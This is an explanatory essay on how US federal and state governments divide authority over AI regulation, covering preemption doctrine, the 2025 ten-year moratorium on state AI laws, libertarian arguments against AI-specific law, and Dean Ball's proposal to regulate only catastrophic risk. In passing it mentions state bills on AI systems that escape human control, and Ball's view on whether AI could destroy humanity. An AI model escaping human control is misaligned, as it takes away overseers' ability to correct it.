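# Which AI Risks Warrant Federal Regulation, State Regulation or None

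## Federal and state power over AI, and the tests for dividing it

Both Congress and the state legislatures can pass laws on artificial intelligence (AI), and so far the states have passed most of them. Congress has passed a narrow statute on nonconsensual intimate images, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, but no general law on how companies build or use AI. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). The bills cover subjects as varied as deepfakes, biased decision software and AI systems that escape human control.

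The dispute is over which of these risks need new law and who should write it. For each risk, Congress can set a national rule, states can set their own, or both can leave the harm to courts and agencies under existing law, such as negligence, fraud or civil-rights law. One influential position favors federal rules for catastrophic risk (roughly, the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does a billion dollars of damage). It opposes new laws on discrimination by algorithms, on prices set from a customer's data and on products designed to be hard to stop using.

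### Who may make the law

States can legislate to protect their residents' health, safety and welfare without a specific grant of authority. This is called the police power, and it is the basis for zoning, professional licensing and much consumer protection. Congress has only the powers listed in the Constitution. One of these, the power to regulate commerce among the states, clearly covers AI, as the law professor David Rubenstein notes in *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025). So both levels of government may act on most AI questions.

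When federal and state laws conflict, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It is express when Congress says in a statute that states may not regulate a matter, and implied when a court infers that intent from the federal law's structure and purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides implied preemption into two kinds. Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for states to add to it. Conflict preemption applies where nobody could obey both laws, or where the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In doubtful cases, courts should presume that Congress meant to leave state law standing. Rubenstein finds that courts apply this presumption inconsistently, and thinks it far from clear how they would apply it to a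 state law on the most powerful AI models, which would affect both local safety and national interests.

Congress does not displace state law by staying silent. It also cannot simply order states to stop legislating. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on states' legalizing sports betting because the statute gave orders to states and regulated no private conduct. Congress may still choose deregulation, but on Rubenstein's reading it then has to give private parties a federal right to act. Even when Congress is silent, courts read the Constitution to forbid state laws that discriminate against out-of-state business or burden interstate commerce clearly out of proportion to their local benefits.

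A federal rule can set a floor or a ceiling for state regulation. A floor is a minimum standard that leaves states free to require more. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law group, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, under which states may adopt, and have adopted, stricter water standards than the federal ones. According to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy (2022), a floor is drafted as an express preemption clause with a second clause that preserves stricter state laws. A ceiling is a standard that states may not exceed. The federal statute on medical devices has this effect because it bars states from setting requirements different from the federal ones.

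This is much of what is at stake for companies, because under a federal floor they may still have to satisfy the strictest state. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced that her bill on frontier AI would become a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) raised the question of whether a floor leaves industry with the patchwork of state laws it already has.

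The scope of preemption is a separate choice from the strictness of the federal standard. Charlie Bullock argues in *AI Federalism* (2025) that the scope of preemption should match the scope of the federal policy, in some cases nearly one for one. Under this approach, a federal statute protecting whistleblowers at AI companies would preempt state AI whistleblower laws but not state rules on self-driving cars. A broader federal scheme could justify broader preemption.

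### Building a model, using a model, and laws that never mention AI

Much of the argument is about whether a law governs how a company builds a model or how people use it. Kevin Frazier, in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, would let only the federal government regulate the building of frontier models, the most capable ones, and let each state regulate use within its borders. He starts from a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs. Unlike a pig farmer, who can build separate pens for the California market, an AI company cannot train a separate model for one state, because that would take another billion-dollar training run. One state's training rule therefore binds people everywhere, including those who cannot vote in that state.

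That is a good argument against rules that change the training itself, but a much weaker one against rules that require a company to publish its safety practices or report an accident, since the company can comply without altering the model that anyone else receives. When Fu and Phillips-Robins examined state bills on developers in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, most were of this milder kind. They still think the federal case is strongest for model development, on economic grounds: the up-front costs are enormous, serving one more customer costs little, and the product is much the same everywhere.

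Rules on building AI are also less precise than rules on its use. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a model that can write a phishing email can also write honest marketing copy, and that its knowledge of virology can help with a vaccine or a weapon. A rule on use can forbid the harmful uses and permit the others, though someone then has to monitor how people use the system. Rules on building therefore suit the few harms that a regulator can recognize without knowing the circumstances. Some laws combine the two approaches. Colorado's 2024 act on automated decisions placed duties on both developers and deployers (the businesses that use a system on people) to address discrimination that appears only once a landlord or an employer uses the system.

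The other test is whether a law singles out AI. A generally applicable law covers AI along with everything else. For example, a lender who turns applicants away because of their race breaks civil-rights law whether a clerk or a program made the decision. Bills to preempt state AI law usually have to specify how they treat such laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a June 2026 draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would preempt state rules aimed at model development for three years. The draft would have left in place both generally applicable laws and state laws on what happens after deployment, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

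### The tests

Fu and Phillips-Robins report that economists start by leaving each issue to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policy. A single state fits that description poorly when harm crosses its border. A pathogen made with AI's help would not stay in one state, and a state that guarded against it would be paying to protect everyone. Compliance costs also cross borders, sometimes when the harm does not. If tenant-screening software treats applicants in Denver unfairly, the injury is in Denver, but a Colorado rule on the software's maker may raise costs for landlords in Ohio. The local harm is a reason for state law and the costs in Ohio are a reason for federal law, unless Colorado applies its rule to the Denver landlord instead. Bullock's example of a mixed case is airport noise, a neighborhood nuisance caused by interstate airlines.

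The best-known estimate of what uniform rules would save comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, which values preemption at about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the adoption and productivity assumptions are CCIA's own. The figure is therefore mostly a growth forecast and a poor measure of what companies now spend on complying with different state laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that differences among state laws justify preemption only if there is a truly national market in which scale matters more than local choice. They cite a count of 107 AI laws in 41 states in 2024, most of them narrow. Twenty-two states had banned AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and sixteen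 had set up bodies to study AI. In September 2025, they judged conflict among state rules on model development "plausible, but unrealized." Rubenstein accepts that a patchwork of state laws costs companies money and burdens small ones most, but he thinks the industry is partly responsible for it because it lobbied against federal rules.

Expertise is a reason to assign some risks to the federal government and others to the states. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) employs thousands of scientists, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear facility. Few state agencies could do anything similar. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already evaluates models for national-security risks, though Fu and Phillips-Robins considered the government well behind Britain's in technical capacity. State regulators know their own housing and insurance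 markets. David Beier, once Vice President Al Gore's chief domestic policy adviser, proposes a similar division in The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He would give the federal government the lead on cybersecurity, defense, and biological and chemical weapons, and leave electricity rates, water use and injury lawsuits to the states.

Rubenstein favors the old argument that states are laboratories for policy, because fifty legislatures can try things in parallel and correct mistakes sooner than one. Even a failed bill can be informative. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on extreme risks from powerful models, but the bill forced AI companies that had told Congress they welcomed oversight to show which oversight they would oppose. There are probably fewer than fifty experiments, however. Rubenstein observes that state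 AI policy often follows party lines, and that if the strictest state's rule becomes everyone's rule, the country is running only one experiment. A state law also needs an expiry date and an independent evaluation to serve as an experiment, and Frazier asks states for both.

Whether a harm can be undone helps determine when the law should step in, but bears only indirectly on which government should write it. Curl and Rozenshtein prefer prevention where a remedy would come too late. Nobody can reverse a death, and an attack on a power grid may be over before a court hears of it. But prevention requires lawmakers to predict the harm, and they may forbid too much. Waiting lets them learn from real cases, though people may be hurt in the meantime.

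Relying on existing law also means waiting, because civil-rights and consumer law generally applies after someone shows harm. In the R Street Institute's *Congress should lead on AI policy, not the states*, Frazier and Adam Thierer would leave states free to enforce the laws of this kind they already have, but would have Congress limit new state requirements for audits and impact assessments. This avoids duplicate rules, but existing law can be hard to use. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that a victim of discrimination can more easily sue the employer or landlord than the company that supplied the software. Curl and Rozenshtein add that some injuries are too small for any one person to litigate, even if they are large in total. But they also warn that a new rule no agency can enforce may be worse than none, because it burdens the companies that comply and gives the public an illusion of oversight.

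The last test is whether people agree on the values at stake. Hardly anyone wants AI to help make a bioweapon, so a national rule against that overrides few people's convictions. People disagree more about what is fair in lending or hiring. Curl and Rozenshtein report that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible with one another. Rubenstein's case for the states rests largely on such disagreement. It holds that a single national policy needs agreement on what to aim for, that the country is "nowhere close" to it, and that state law lets more people live under rules they prefer. People who see equal treatment as a basic right may reply that it should not vary by state.

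Political camps weigh these tests differently, and none is united:

- Libertarians tend to weigh the cost of rules to innovation and speech most, which leads Frazier and Thierer to want a national framework, while Reilly Stephens, in *AI Innovation During a New Era of Federalism*, sees value in states as laboratories.
- Conservatives tend to weigh local self-government, the theme of the Washington Examiner's *Federalism doesn't end with artificial intelligence*, against national strength, and The Next Web (2026) described a Republican state legislator defending a bill on frontier developers against a Republican White House.
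- Progressives tend to weigh protection from discrimination and corporate power most, and the Center for American Progress's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* opposes preemption, yet Trahan, a Democrat, co-wrote the June 2026 draft.

### How Congress divided authority over earlier technologies

Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at how Congress had handled the same choice for car emissions. In the early 1960s, as smog worsened over Los Angeles, California issued the country's first limits on car emissions. Carmakers opposed the limits and lost, then argued that California was a special case that other states need not follow. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own rules, the industry asked for a national standard. Congress authorized federal emissions rules in 1965. In 1967 it overrode state rules but let only California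 seek a waiver, and carmakers could accept two standards but not more.

Congress acted faster on genetically modified food. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on it. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a statute that barred state labeling rules and substituted a far weaker federal one. No other state had a requirement in force, but Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would start if enough other states joined them, and about half the states had proposals pending. Experts broadly agreed that the food posed no added risk. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress has reason to override an outlier state when its rule is flawed and has a real prospect of becoming the national standard. In September 2025 they found no AI law that met this test. Colorado's came closest, but other states were not copying it.

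In both cases, Congress replaced the state rules it displaced with a federal rule, as it usually does. It acted after state laws had begun to multiply but before they had become entrenched. Bullock finds the same gradual back-and-forth in the history of electricity, railroads and the internet. He grants that a polarized Congress may now find step-by-step preemption harder, and that premature rules can become hard to change. These histories also don't establish whether Congress's approach worked. Critics accuse both the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of slowing innovation more than safety requires, so a company that asks for one national regulator may get a strict one.

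Congress has sometimes decided that nobody should regulate. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 cut back federal control of fares and routes and barred the states from replacing it with their own. By then governments had decades of experience with air travel, and the bar covered only airlines' "rates, routes, or services." States kept their laws on many other matters, including damaged luggage and airport zoning.

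## The 2025 proposal to bar state AI laws for ten years

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill contained no federal rules to replace them. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, compared the proposal to airline deregulation and to Congress's light treatment of the early internet. Libertarians who defended the bar argued more generally that AI needs few or no laws of its own. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the bar from the bill.

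### What Section 43201 would have barred

Section 43201 of the House version of *H.R. 1*, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c) would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws, but they would have had little reason to while they couldn't enforce them.

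The definitions were broad. An AI system was any tool that operates "in whole or in part" using AI. An automated decision system was any process derived from machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. An ordinary credit score fits that definition, and a spreadsheet formula that ranks job applicants probably does too.

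States could still enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty. The House added this exception late, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, an article from the association of privacy professionals, which also recorded the bill's 215–214 passage. The other exception was harder to interpret, because it set three conditions:

- The law's primary purpose and effect had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed its adoption.
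- The law could not place substantive requirements on AI, unless they came from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way.
- Any fee had to be reasonable, based on cost and equal for comparable systems.

The word "and" joined these conditions, so on a literal reading a law had to meet all three. An ordinary civil-rights law would fail the first because it isn't intended to help AI. Frazier and Thierer instead list the conditions as separate exceptions, any one of which would exempt a law. The drafters probably meant that, because otherwise the words about generally applicable law would have almost no effect. A court might also have held that a civil-rights law doesn't "regulate" AI in the first place, but a state would have had to go to court to find out.

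Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed the state laws at risk in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. The list included obvious targets, such as Colorado's act on automated decisions and a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. It also included laws that have little to do with AI models. Colorado and three cities had banned software that sets rents, seventeen states let consumers opt out of automated profiling, and Maryland had set conditions on the AI that its own agencies buy. Because of the criminal exception, a state could still have prosecuted someone for spreading a sexual deepfake, but the victim would have lost any right to sue that the state had created for such images. Cantwell opposed the bar and had reason to read it broadly, though she marked some laws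 as only possibly affected, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that protects a person's voice against imitation, including by AI.

### Broadband money, five years and the vote

The bar was in a budget reconciliation bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most others need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Byrd rule excludes provisions that have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one, so a flat ban on enforcing state laws looked vulnerable.

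On June 5, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal grants. His draft barred states that enforced AI laws from receiving further money from a $42 billion program to extend broadband, according to the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). A later draft restricted only access to a new $500 million fund, the Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The Senate parliamentarian advised that Cruz's proposal complied with the Byrd rule.

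Whether the older money was safe remained in dispute. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, pointed to a clause that let the Commerce Department take back grant funds from a noncompliant state and was not limited to new funds. A state that accepted a share of the $500 million and later enforced an AI law, even by mistake, could lose its entire broadband grant. Cantwell's *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* put the new money at only 1.2% of the program. Bullock and Arnold also thought that companies could probably sue to block a state's enforcement, as courts have allowed under the Airline Deregulation Act. In that case, a lenient Commerce Department would not have protected the states.

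Opposition came from both parties. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* reported that 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the proposal. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) listed 260 Republicans, 259 Democrats and one Independent as signers of a letter from state legislators opposing it.

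Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was an early opponent, but on June 29 she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the ten years to five. It also named laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and a person's name, voice or likeness as examples of generally applicable laws, which states could keep enforcing only if the laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

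That condition probably undid the exemptions. Arnold and Bullock (2025) observed that the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on AI is disproportionate more or less by design. The compromise would thus have failed to protect the law Blackburn most wanted to save. It also subjected truly general laws, such as those on data protection, to a new test, although the earlier draft had exempted them outright. More than 130 organizations made a similar objection, according to *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a release from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee. Thierer disagreed. In the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, he read the new wording as a clarification that only added examples of laws the bar already spared, and he suspected some critics of looking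 for an excuse.

Blackburn dropped the deal within a day. She told Axios (2025) that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most," and that Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy. She did not object to preemption as such. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators, and Conservatives*, Blackburn (2025) describes states as acting first and Congress then choosing the best of their approaches for a national standard. Cruz instead blamed outside interests and said that the compromise would have "passed easily" had she stayed with it (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Associated Press).

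Blackburn then joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment after four in the morning on July 1, and even Cruz voted for it. The only vote against the amendment came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the budget bill as a whole.

The lopsided vote makes the bar seem less likely to pass than it was. Two days earlier, the outcome was still uncertain. Axios calculated that if every Democrat voted to strike the bar, four Republicans would have to join them. The IAPP counted Blackburn among four Republican senators who had vocally opposed the provision from the start. If she had kept to the deal, the amendment might have fallen one vote short. The Senate never voted on the five-year version, because Cruz withdrew it.

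### The libertarian case against AI-specific law

The first argument for the bar is that a legislature regulating a new technology early has to guess what harms it will cause, and the rule stays on the books after the technology has changed. A post from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this complaint about Colorado's law, which it says places fixed requirements on a rapidly changing technology. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, told a House subcommittee that America tries new technologies before regulating them, whereas Europe regulates first and treats inventors as guilty of some future crime until they prove otherwise. He cites the internet as evidence, since Congress chose in the 1990s not to solve every hypothetical problem in advance and the United States went on to lead almost every part of digital commerce. That history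 is suggestive, but the country also had deep capital markets, strong universities and a very large home market, so it is hard to say how much of the success was due to the law.

On this view, waiting is tolerable because people who are harmed already have legal remedies. A company that deceives customers with a chatbot breaks consumer-protection law, and one that sells a dangerous product can face a negligence suit. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, said that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books." The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* finds that most supposed AI harms are familiar legal problems in a new form, and concludes that the law should address harmful results regardless of the tool that caused them. The Cato Institute adds that for many of the harms people worry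 about, the problem is the person misusing the technology.

Libertarians who favor preemption want Congress to write most AI rules, if there are to be any, because the market is national. The Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* argues that there is no reason for data to stop at state borders. Thierer adds that AI systems become more valuable as more people use them, so splitting the market makes them less valuable to everyone. He also thinks that conflicting state rules would weaken the country against China.

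The last part of the argument is that a large state's rules can affect the whole country. A company that can't afford to leave California may build its product to California's rules and sell that version everywhere. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the FTC who now heads AI policy at the libertarian Abundance Institute, accepts state policy experiments as long as their effects stay inside the state. "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment," he told Nicastro (2025), in *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*, giving California's rulemaking on automated decisions as an example. The Cato Institute fears that a company might withhold a product from the whole country to avoid breaking one state's law. It thinks even friendly state programs can add up to a burden, because if each state runs its own "sandbox," in which companies may test products under relaxed rules,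 a company needs fifty separate approvals.

Large companies can bear these costs better than small ones. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* suggests that people who want regulation to restrain big technology companies should ask why Anthropic, a leading AI developer, is calling for it. A firm with a large legal department can comply with complicated rules that would keep a start-up out of the market. This is a reason to suspect a company's motives, but it doesn't settle whether a given rule is good, since a company may also support a rule because it believes in it.

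Most of these writers want government to have some role. Thierer would have Congress preempt state regulation of frontier models and assign the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its parent agency to oversee the models' safety. He would also preempt state requirements for bias audits, but would let states act on the use of AI by police, in schools and in elections. He is open to new federal rules on transparency or liability if they are light. He considered two methods of limiting state laws acceptable, a bar on the states or preemption of specific kinds of state law. Others have proposed a shorter pause, such as the three-year "learning period" that the policy analyst Dean Ball favors.

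### How many laws, and at what cost

Thierer told Congress that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending nationwide, with almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. Most AI bills do not become law. By Curl and Rozenshtein's count, states enacted about one in eight of those introduced in 2025. In *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws*, MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counts 99 laws enacted in 2024 and another 61 by mid-May 2025. The Cato Institute reports over 1,000 bills considered and more than 160 laws passed, but its count of laws includes those that only commission studies.

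The number of laws is a poor measure of burden. A law that sets up a study commission costs companies nothing, and the proposed bar would have exempted laws that ease the adoption of AI. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* found at least 31 AI bills in California's 2025 session and described most as "manageable for the industry," but warned that each new rule would do a little more damage.

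There is less evidence on what compliance costs. Thierer called the costs serious in his statement but gave no dollar figure, though his notes cite outside estimates. The trade group CCIA's $600 billion estimate is mostly a forecast of faster growth. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of rules, but he was an interested party describing a situation that did not yet exist. Frazier and Thierer give the more concrete example of two pending bills, one in New York and one in Illinois, that would each have required developers to file a different kind of report and undergo regular outside audits. They grant that this may not seem too onerous but argue that such costs add up, especially for smaller labs.

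The closest precedent is state privacy law. Businesses have long complained that California's privacy act is expensive to follow and that states' differing consent rules are hard to reconcile, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. Opponents of the bar writing in AI Frontiers knew of no clear case in which a company could not obey two states' AI laws at once, though they accepted that the added burden can be inefficient and costly. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* says the complaint about differing state rules "rings hollow," since nearly every other consumer industry copes with them.

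In 2025 the patchwork argument rested more on a prediction than on a measured cost. This doesn't refute the argument, because the point of acting early is to avoid the cost. But supporters of the bar objected to states acting on forecasts about AI, even though they were asking Congress to act on a forecast about regulation.

### A bar with no federal rule behind it

Most critics objected mainly that the bar would have removed state law without replacing it. The article in AI Frontiers called it "a prohibition, not preemption," because preemption traditionally replaces state rules with federal ones. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers that without federal action the bar would let companies sell dangerous products with impunity. The Carnegie Endowment study (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) judged universal preemption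 "likely unnecessary for now" and suggested that Congress start with national-security risks and perhaps transparency.

Frazier and Thierer reply that Congress has overridden state laws before without writing federal rules to replace them. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 overrode state and local laws that kept companies from offering telephone and similar services. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred special taxes on internet access and online sales. In both cases, Congress relied on the laws it left in place.

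These precedents are narrower than the bar. The 1998 act dealt with taxes, and the 1996 act dealt with an industry that already had a federal regulator, the Federal Communications Commission. Section 43201 would have covered software in hiring, housing, medicine, elections and state government. Frazier and Thierer also note that Congress could have passed AI laws at any time during the ten years. But the bar would have made that less likely. Carmakers asked for a national emissions standard only when other states began to follow California, and the bar would have spared AI companies that pressure.

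### How far existing law would have reached

The lack of a federal replacement would matter much less if existing law could address the same risks. Chilson said that civil-rights and privacy laws were "completely unaffected by the moratorium," and that a state could keep a rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves by extending it to all similar systems, AI or not. Tech Policy Press' *Why both sides are right and wrong about a moratorium* found the claim arguably right in at least some cases. In The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, said that one could reasonably read the exceptions to protect state privacy law, but that nobody could count on courts to agree when the bar's overall purpose was so sweeping.

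The broad definitions made this worse. Frazier and Thierer advise a state worried about biased lending to strengthen its anti-discrimination rules for all automated decision-making systems used in lending, rather than pass a law on "AI-driven discrimination." But the bar explicitly protected automated decision systems, so it would seem to have blocked a law aimed at them unless the state wrote the rule to cover human loan officers as well. General civil-rights law already covers both, but it doesn't require anyone to test software before using it, and the bar would have blocked that kind of requirement.

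Existing law also fits some new harms badly. Before the ELVIS Act, Tennessee's law on the commercial use of a person's identity did not cover the voice, and cheap voice cloning made that gap matter. Libertarians can answer that the state should protect voices against every kind of imitation. That would work, and it is often the better way to draft a law, but it has a drawback for libertarians because a technology-neutral rule reaches more people than a rule about AI. Chilson's fix for chatbot disclosure, for example, would keep the rule but extend it to companies that don't use AI.

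Garcia's lawsuit gives some support to each side. She could sue without a special chatbot law, and Cruz's Senate draft expressly preserved common law, the judge-made law that includes negligence. But she sued after her son's death, when no remedy could undo the harm. The libertarian argument is weaker for such harms than for those that money or a court order can put right.

### The libertarian worry about Washington

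The idea of barring state AI laws soon came back. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought Congress might not try again soon because Republican support had collapsed, with governors and the conservative House Freedom Caucus opposed. Alvarez (2025) of the Center for American Progress wrote that by mid-November, House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill. President Trump supported that attempt and later turned to an executive order. Reason reported that three House Republicans, Thomas Massie, Chip Roy and Marjorie Taylor Greene, opposed the defense-bill version as federal overreach.

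Their objection is a particular problem for libertarians, because someone who distrusts regulators has reason to distrust a single national one most of all. A company can leave a state with a foolish rule, or at least point to a neighboring state that does well without it, whereas a foolish federal rule applies everywhere and leaves no state without it for comparison. Once Congress has pushed the states aside, a later Congress or president with different views could regulate AI nationally with no state alternatives in place. Hung (2026), a law-review article arguing for cooperation between the two levels of government, describes Section 43201(c) as a threat to "erase the space for any local voice."

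The Cato Institute supports preemption and shares part of this fear. It warns Congress against displacing state law in ways that give federal agencies more "unchecked authority" over AI. It objected to a draft executive order that would have had the FTC determine which state laws affect the truthfulness of AI, because a federal ruling on what is true also threatens free speech. The same criticism applies to Thierer's plan, which would give a federal agency oversight of frontier models and more power and money to carry it out.

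Supporters of preemption can point out that the 2025 proposal created no new federal power over private companies' AI, which Congress could already regulate. They can also argue that if California's rules become the national standard, power is already concentrated in one legislature. This second argument applies well to a rule that changes how a company trains a model, but hardly at all to Maryland's conditions on the software its own agencies buy.

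## Dean Ball's case for regulating only catastrophic risk

Dean Ball shares most of the libertarian objections to AI law, including the fear of a powerful federal regulator, but he wants government to regulate catastrophic risk. He was the main staff author of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. In October 2025 he published a draft federal statute, and he explained the beliefs behind it in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay published by early May 2026 in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. OpenAI hired him in June 2026 to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*).

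### The essay

Ball opposes "literally almost all AI regulation." He wants no new laws on algorithmic discrimination, addiction or pricing. He especially dislikes rules on "algorithmic design" and doesn't want judges and juries second-guessing a company's design choices, though he thinks American injury law is heading that way. He also rejects pauses in AI development and taxes meant to protect jobs. He expects existing law and private problem-solving to handle most everyday difficulties, though he thinks much of that law is terrible and would repeal whole areas of it.

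In the essay, Ball states his beliefs without arguing against each kind of law in turn. He gives more of his reasons elsewhere. He told Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that his big concern was locking society into a suboptimal arrangement. In *Be It Enacted*, the post that introduced his draft statute, he called AI "too nascent for novel statute." He also suspected that states were regulating AI partly because legal and constitutional barriers had kept them from regulating social media. These arguments are mostly about timing, so they should weaken as the technology matures, but his objection to juries judging design is one of principle.

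His exception covers extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing an advanced AI system. Ball says the danger is no longer hypothetical, because some AI systems might already let an attacker cripple hospitals, banks or power plants, and he expects biological weapons to become a live problem soon. He gives four reasons for government to act:

- Death and destruction on a large scale are very bad.
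- National defense is one of the main reasons to have a state at all.
- Companies have too little incentive to prevent a disaster that would cost more than everything they own.
- The national-security agencies will get involved anyway, because they won't ignore a technology that America or its enemies could use as a weapon.

Ball thinks the last reason may be the most important. He fears that once Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state, understands frontier AI, it will try to keep the technology for itself and a chosen few. He saw the Department of War's fight with Anthropic, which the department had declared a supply-chain risk, as a warning. He thinks libertarians who deny the catastrophic risks are only delaying the state briefly. He would rather they help write rules that also limit the government.

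The essay describes those rules only briefly. Ball wants private institutions to stand between the government and the leading AI companies. He borrows the economist Tyler Cowen's phrase "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" for measures that improve safety somewhat and give governments some control but not too much. The best-developed version is the independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government to check whether AI systems meet safety goals the government sets. Companies that volunteer for the checks get a certificate and sometimes legal protection.

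The essay also doesn't discuss whether Congress or the states should make these rules. Its national-defense argument suggests Congress, and *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (Ball and Rozenshtein, 2024) had argued that only the federal government should regulate models themselves. Ball had softened this position by June 2026, when he spoke well of some states' safety-disclosure laws in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He said the real problem with a patchwork of state laws came from laws such as Illinois's ban on AI therapy.

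Ball says he thinks like a classical liberal but loves like a conservative, and describes himself as torn between the two. As a classical liberal, he regards the state as a "tragic necessity" and limits it to a few tasks, including defense. As a conservative, he distrusts grand plans to remake the world, including libertarian ones, and believes that the most important problems have no solution. These views help explain why he accepts a permanent, imperfect arrangement that neither frees the industry completely nor puts the government in charge.

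His exception leaves out the possibility that AI itself destroys humanity. When Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, asked why in the comments on Hyperdimensional, Ball answered that work on making AI behave as intended had gone better than many researchers expected. He added that companies will keep their data from one another's AI agents, so no single system will have all the information, and that intelligence helps greatly with practical problems but only up to a point. He conceded only that an AI might design a disease capable of wiping out humanity, which doesn't change his policy because he already supports strong protections against biological weapons.

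### The draft statute, clause by clause

Ball's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Be It Enacted* (2025) dates to October 2, would require large developers to publish more about their models. In return, states could not impose rules on developers in four subject areas for three years.

Section 4 leaves injury claims to the common law. Under it, courts should consider how a developer distributed its model, for example as a hosted service or as a file anyone can download, and who had "material control," meaning the practical ability and legal authority to change the system in the situation that caused the harm. A company that runs its own chatbot would usually have this control, and one that released a downloadable model usually wouldn't. The section creates no new right to sue, no defense and no presumption,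 so its effect would depend on how judges apply it.

Ball came to rely on the common law only after what he calls a change of heart. A reader had objected that his earlier posts on Hyperdimensional treated liability mainly as a matter of contract, although a bystander injured by an AI system has no contract with its developer. Ball now thinks that the common law already holds AI companies to account, whereas Section 230, a federal statute, has shielded internet services from many lawsuits. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, makes a fuller case for negligence law, arguing that its generality suits models that can do many things. According to the summary of his article in The ALI Adviser, injury law will largely govern the development of frontier AI until formal regulation improves.

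The 2026 essay is hard to reconcile with this part of the draft. A suit like Megan Garcia's, over a chatbot's treatment of a teenager, may well require a jury to decide whether the company designed the chatbot with reasonable care. If juries shouldn't judge design, the common law protects people much less than the draft assumes.

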